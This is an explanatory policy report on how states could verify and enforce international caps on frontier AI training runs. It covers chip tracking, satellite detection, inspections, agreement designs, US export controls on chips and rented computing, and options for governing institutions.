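For new chips, the consent of a few U.S. partners matters most. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies, two South Korean and one American, make the high-speed memory these chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore track nearly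 every advanced chip made outside China from the factory to its buyer. But they would need the consent of the country where a chip ends up to find out what the buyer does with it.

### Checking a cap on training runs

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, this is how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach the cap, and what a satellite would see:

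| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | A very large data centre |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Inspectors would start by counting the chips in each country's declared data centres. They would record the chips' identifying numbers and set up cameras. They could also use tamper-evident seals, as inspectors of nuclear material have done (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that countries could begin this immediately if they let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine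 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Inspectors would notice if a declared chip disappeared, but they would not see chips that a country never declared.

The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it located only 15% of the total in its survey of large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips.

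Chips could also report their own location. A chip would reply to messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show how far away it could be. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put it no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would make some visits unnecessary, but it requires new chips or an added processor. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device reply in its place.

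Next, inspectors would look for undeclared data centres. Satellites can already do some of this without anyone's permission. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis. They also say that if a state actively concealed a site, outsiders could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Electricity records might reveal it, but only if the local utility handed them over.

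Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 megawatts.

Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre's operator account for its chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can explain only 7 million, the rest could have performed about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the 10^25 cap. A developer would need nearly three years of such gaps to hide a banned run at that site, or less than four months if the cap were 10^24.

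A verifier could test the explanation by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the declared work and comparing the results. If 5% of the parts were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false part about 95% of the time. Both sides would have to trust the computer that reran the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", because it would handle a developer's code and data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to collect evidence about what chips do: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure signs such as power use. The RAND working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, concludes that a determined state could probably get round all three until researchers make substantial progress. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could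 design and test one kind of monitoring processor, suitable for existing chips, in under two years. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions as unfinished.

A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could, for instance, divide the chips into groups of 128 and restrict the data that flows between groups. That would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but not enough for efficient training. Inspectors would not have to see any code. However, developers now do much of their training by having a model produce answers and rewarding the good ones. This kind of training resembles ordinary use, so the method would miss some of it.

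Developers could also spread one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with around 5,000 chips each, which satellites might miss. Inspectors would then have to check fairly small data centres as well as the giant ones.

Employees may know about violations that the equipment misses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 people know about a banned run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 10 people know, it is 18%. Both figures would be much lower in North Korea, where the state can punish an informant's whole family.

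Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across scattered sites. Scher and Thiergart think governments could act sooner, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. How soon a cap could start therefore depends partly on how much access governments would tolerate.

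### When an inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare mainly because of this problem of access. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose a state's weaknesses to its enemies, no deal is possible, even though both sides would save money by arming less. They support this with evidence from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

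A Chinese inspector at an American data centre, or an American inspector at a Chinese one, might need only a count of the chips and a record of what they ran. But the inspector could also learn how a company trains its models, how much of the site the armed forces use, and which power line to attack in a war.

Katzke and Futerman, drawing on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that inspections are safer when a technology is not yet built into the economy. They think superintelligence meets this condition because it does not exist yet. But the data centres that might train it already serve businesses and governments. A cap on computing power avoids part of this difficulty, since a training run above 10^25 FLOP breaks the rule whether its purpose is civilian or military.

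Harack (2026) says in *AI Verification* that new verification methods could make AI agreements credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. For example, a computer that both sides had examined could test a model and report only whether it passed.

Both sides would still have to trust the monitoring equipment. Beijing reportedly worries that Nvidia's H200 chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through American territory on the way to China, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. It would be unlikely to accept an American monitoring device in its most important data centres unless Chinese engineers could inspect the design or help build it.

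The trade-off differs among the three states. China has a lot to hide, but in return for accepting inspections it would gain the right to check American data centres. Russia accepted reciprocal inspections of nuclear missiles, but it has no frontier data centres for Americans to inspect, and it would be very unlikely to let anyone examine its drone software during a war.

North Korea would have the most to fear from inspections. Weisiger writes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small. He was discussing South Asia and the Middle East, but the reasoning also fits North Korea, where an inspector who found a few sites might have found most of what the country has.

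These conditions can change. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman, a change of leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty to make arms control possible. A state that rejects inspectors now may accept them under a later government.

### Four designs for an agreement

The main designs differ in whose consent they need. The entries below are judgements.

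| Design | China | Russia | North Korea | As training gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Would have to admit inspectors | Could delay or veto it | Likely to refuse, or to join and cheat | Every member must agree to lower the cap |
| US-China agreement that others join later | Indispensable | Short of chips until it joins | Short of chips, but could steal models | Outsiders need fewer chips each year |
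| Club that trades chips or markets for compliance | Might join for the newest chips | Sanctions stand in the way | Members could not safely supply it | Access to chips becomes a weaker reward |
| Narrow deals on incidents or weapons | Willing to discuss both | Might share warnings; opposes weapons limits | Little reason to join | Hardly affected, but no limit on training |

A universal treaty would leave no country where a developer could legally train a banned model, but satisfying every state would take time and compromise. If members decided by consensus, North Korea could delay a cap on training that it has no means of exceeding.

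*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take around 18 days to reach the lower training threshold and five years to reach the higher one, so the chip limit fits the training limits fairly well.

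By one estimate, a joint US-Chinese halt would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, compared with about six months for an American pause alone. China's agreement would therefore make the pause last about four times as long, even if no other country joined.

To gain more time than that, members would deny chips to outsiders, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, "disrupt" a project that was heading towards superintelligence. The threat of disruption is hard to believe against Russia or North Korea, because both have nuclear weapons and an attack on their data centres could start a war. Members would have to rely mainly on chip controls and strong protection for model weights. The United States would also give up its lead under the draft, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their institute thinks superintelligence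 built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, so it accepts sacrifices that most governments would not.

A club would reward states for complying. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether each country met common AI standards. Members could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or refuse to sell those countries chips. On a smaller scale, Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States check how a foreign buyer uses its chips instead of banning sales to the buyer's whole country. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to share chips if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse.

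Governments already run a similar club against money laundering, the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries that fall short of its standards. China is a member. The group suspended Russia in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine. North Korea has been on the blacklist for more than a decade, and its hackers still launder stolen cryptocurrency. An AI club would probably divide the three states similarly.

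Narrow deals need the least consent but give the least protection. An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't make the accident less likely. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest first step for Washington and Beijing is to discuss how each sees the risks. Limits on weapons are harder to check than limits on data centres. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of work. Russia could therefore agree to such a limit and break it with little risk of being caught.

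### How fast a cap loses its effect

A cap would steadily weaken as training came to need less computing power. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the halving every eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated. Suppose it takes 100,000 H100s to train a dangerous model in a few months. Training it in the same time would take about 10,000 after two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after six. Such projects would probably become too small to detect by satellite soon after the second year, and states outside the agreement, such as Russia, could assemble enough chips not long afterwards.

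Members could lower the cap each year, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller data centres. Scher and colleagues want to slow the decline in the computing power needed for training by restricting research on better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could use interviews and whistleblowers to check on them.

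This may be the hardest part of their plan to enforce, because people can develop new ideas without a data centre, and one good idea can make a big difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared in 2017, according to an estimate they cite. A secret advance of that size would shorten the agreement's protection by nearly two years.

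The agreement would also need a way to update its limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, a 1991 US-Soviet nuclear treaty, as perhaps the closest precedent. START allowed either side to leave with six months' notice and was to last 15 years, which would be far too long for a fixed cap on computing power.

### Export controls as restriction without consent

Export controls are the main limit that Western governments already impose on all three states without their agreement. On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to rented computing power. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing limits by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

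A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide certain foreign companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule applies to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company renting that many would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

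If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

The rule may not fully survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say it had no authority over renting out computing power, and had supported a bill in Congress to gain it. Data centres that lose Chinese customers could cite this history in court.

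The case of Nvidia's H200 chip shows that Beijing can restrict the chip trade too. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case. It required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, capped sales to China at half of those to American customers, and imposed a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May.

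By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Washington had therefore licensed enough chips for several Chinese companies to train models above that threshold. Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia has halted its shipments without giving a reason.

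The controls have probably reduced China's computing power, but it is hard to say by how much. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. That count could miss smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can rent others abroad. Beijing's own import limits also keep the number down. Despite this small share, Chinese models trail American ones by well under a year, so the gap in ability is not as large as the gap in chips.

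The controls have also created demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before Washington tightened the rules. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says that Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and that Huawei's chips have improved significantly but remain slower than Nvidia's. China would probably have built a chip industry anyway, but the bans gave its companies guaranteed customers.

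Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. Such a wide range suggests that nobody tracks chips well after they are sold. Some transit countries are starting to help track them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

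Supporters of the controls think they give Washington bargaining power, because it could offer to relax them in return for inspections. The controls may also make verification easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is crucial.

Critics think the controls destroy the trust that an agreement would need. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The article also cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who said China had largely refused H200s even before Nvidia stopped sending them.

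Beijing is turning away Nvidia's H200 chips, so it will not concede much to get them. It might concede more for better chips, since the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But Washington allowed the H200 sales in late 2025 and tightened other access less than a year later, so Beijing would have reason to doubt that any new offer would last. American bargaining power will also shrink as Chinese chips improve, so if Washington wants to trade chip access for inspections, it would do better to propose this soon.

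The dispute hardly applies to Russia or North Korea. Neither makes competitive AI chips, and little trust remains for the controls to damage. The controls simply make a dangerous training run there slower and more expensive.

### One institution or many

Somebody would have to run the inspections and revise the cap. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether a single international body should govern AI. Such a body could carry more authority, save poorer countries from attending dozens of separate meetings, and make it harder for governments to choose the most lenient forum. But it might adapt slowly, and it would have to choose between strict rules that drive states away and weak rules that keep them in. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies.

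The world has many institutions so far. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of more than 100 of them. The study found no hierarchy among them, a weak division of labour, and a concentration in Europe.

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared 15 of the most prominent bodies and agreements. They scored each by subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety from its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. China's proposed organisation scored +2, the EU AI Act −2, and the UN's scientific panel and dialogue 0. Bodies that admit only states with shared values tended to emphasise rights and safety, while those open to all states were more likely to emphasise sovereignty and development.

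If that pattern continues, the bodies most concerned with safety will exclude China, and the bodies China prefers will have other priorities. But the score treats safety and development as opposites, so it can't be used to identify a body that takes both seriously. China's own plan lists safety and controllability among its principles. As of June 2026, China's organisation had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no published charter, budget or voting rules.

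The best number of bodies depends on the task. A single body should keep the register of chips. If one body registered American chips and another registered Chinese ones, a chip sold from one country to the other could end up on neither list unless the bodies shared records. Having several bodies test models can help, because different tests catch different faults.

Deciding how to respond to a violation is the hardest task to assign. The UN Security Council would be a poor choice, because China, Russia and the United States could each veto action against themselves. Scher and colleagues would instead start with a council of only the United States and China, which could revise the cap quickly. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would at first have no vote on it, even though the agreement could not track new chips without the companies based there.
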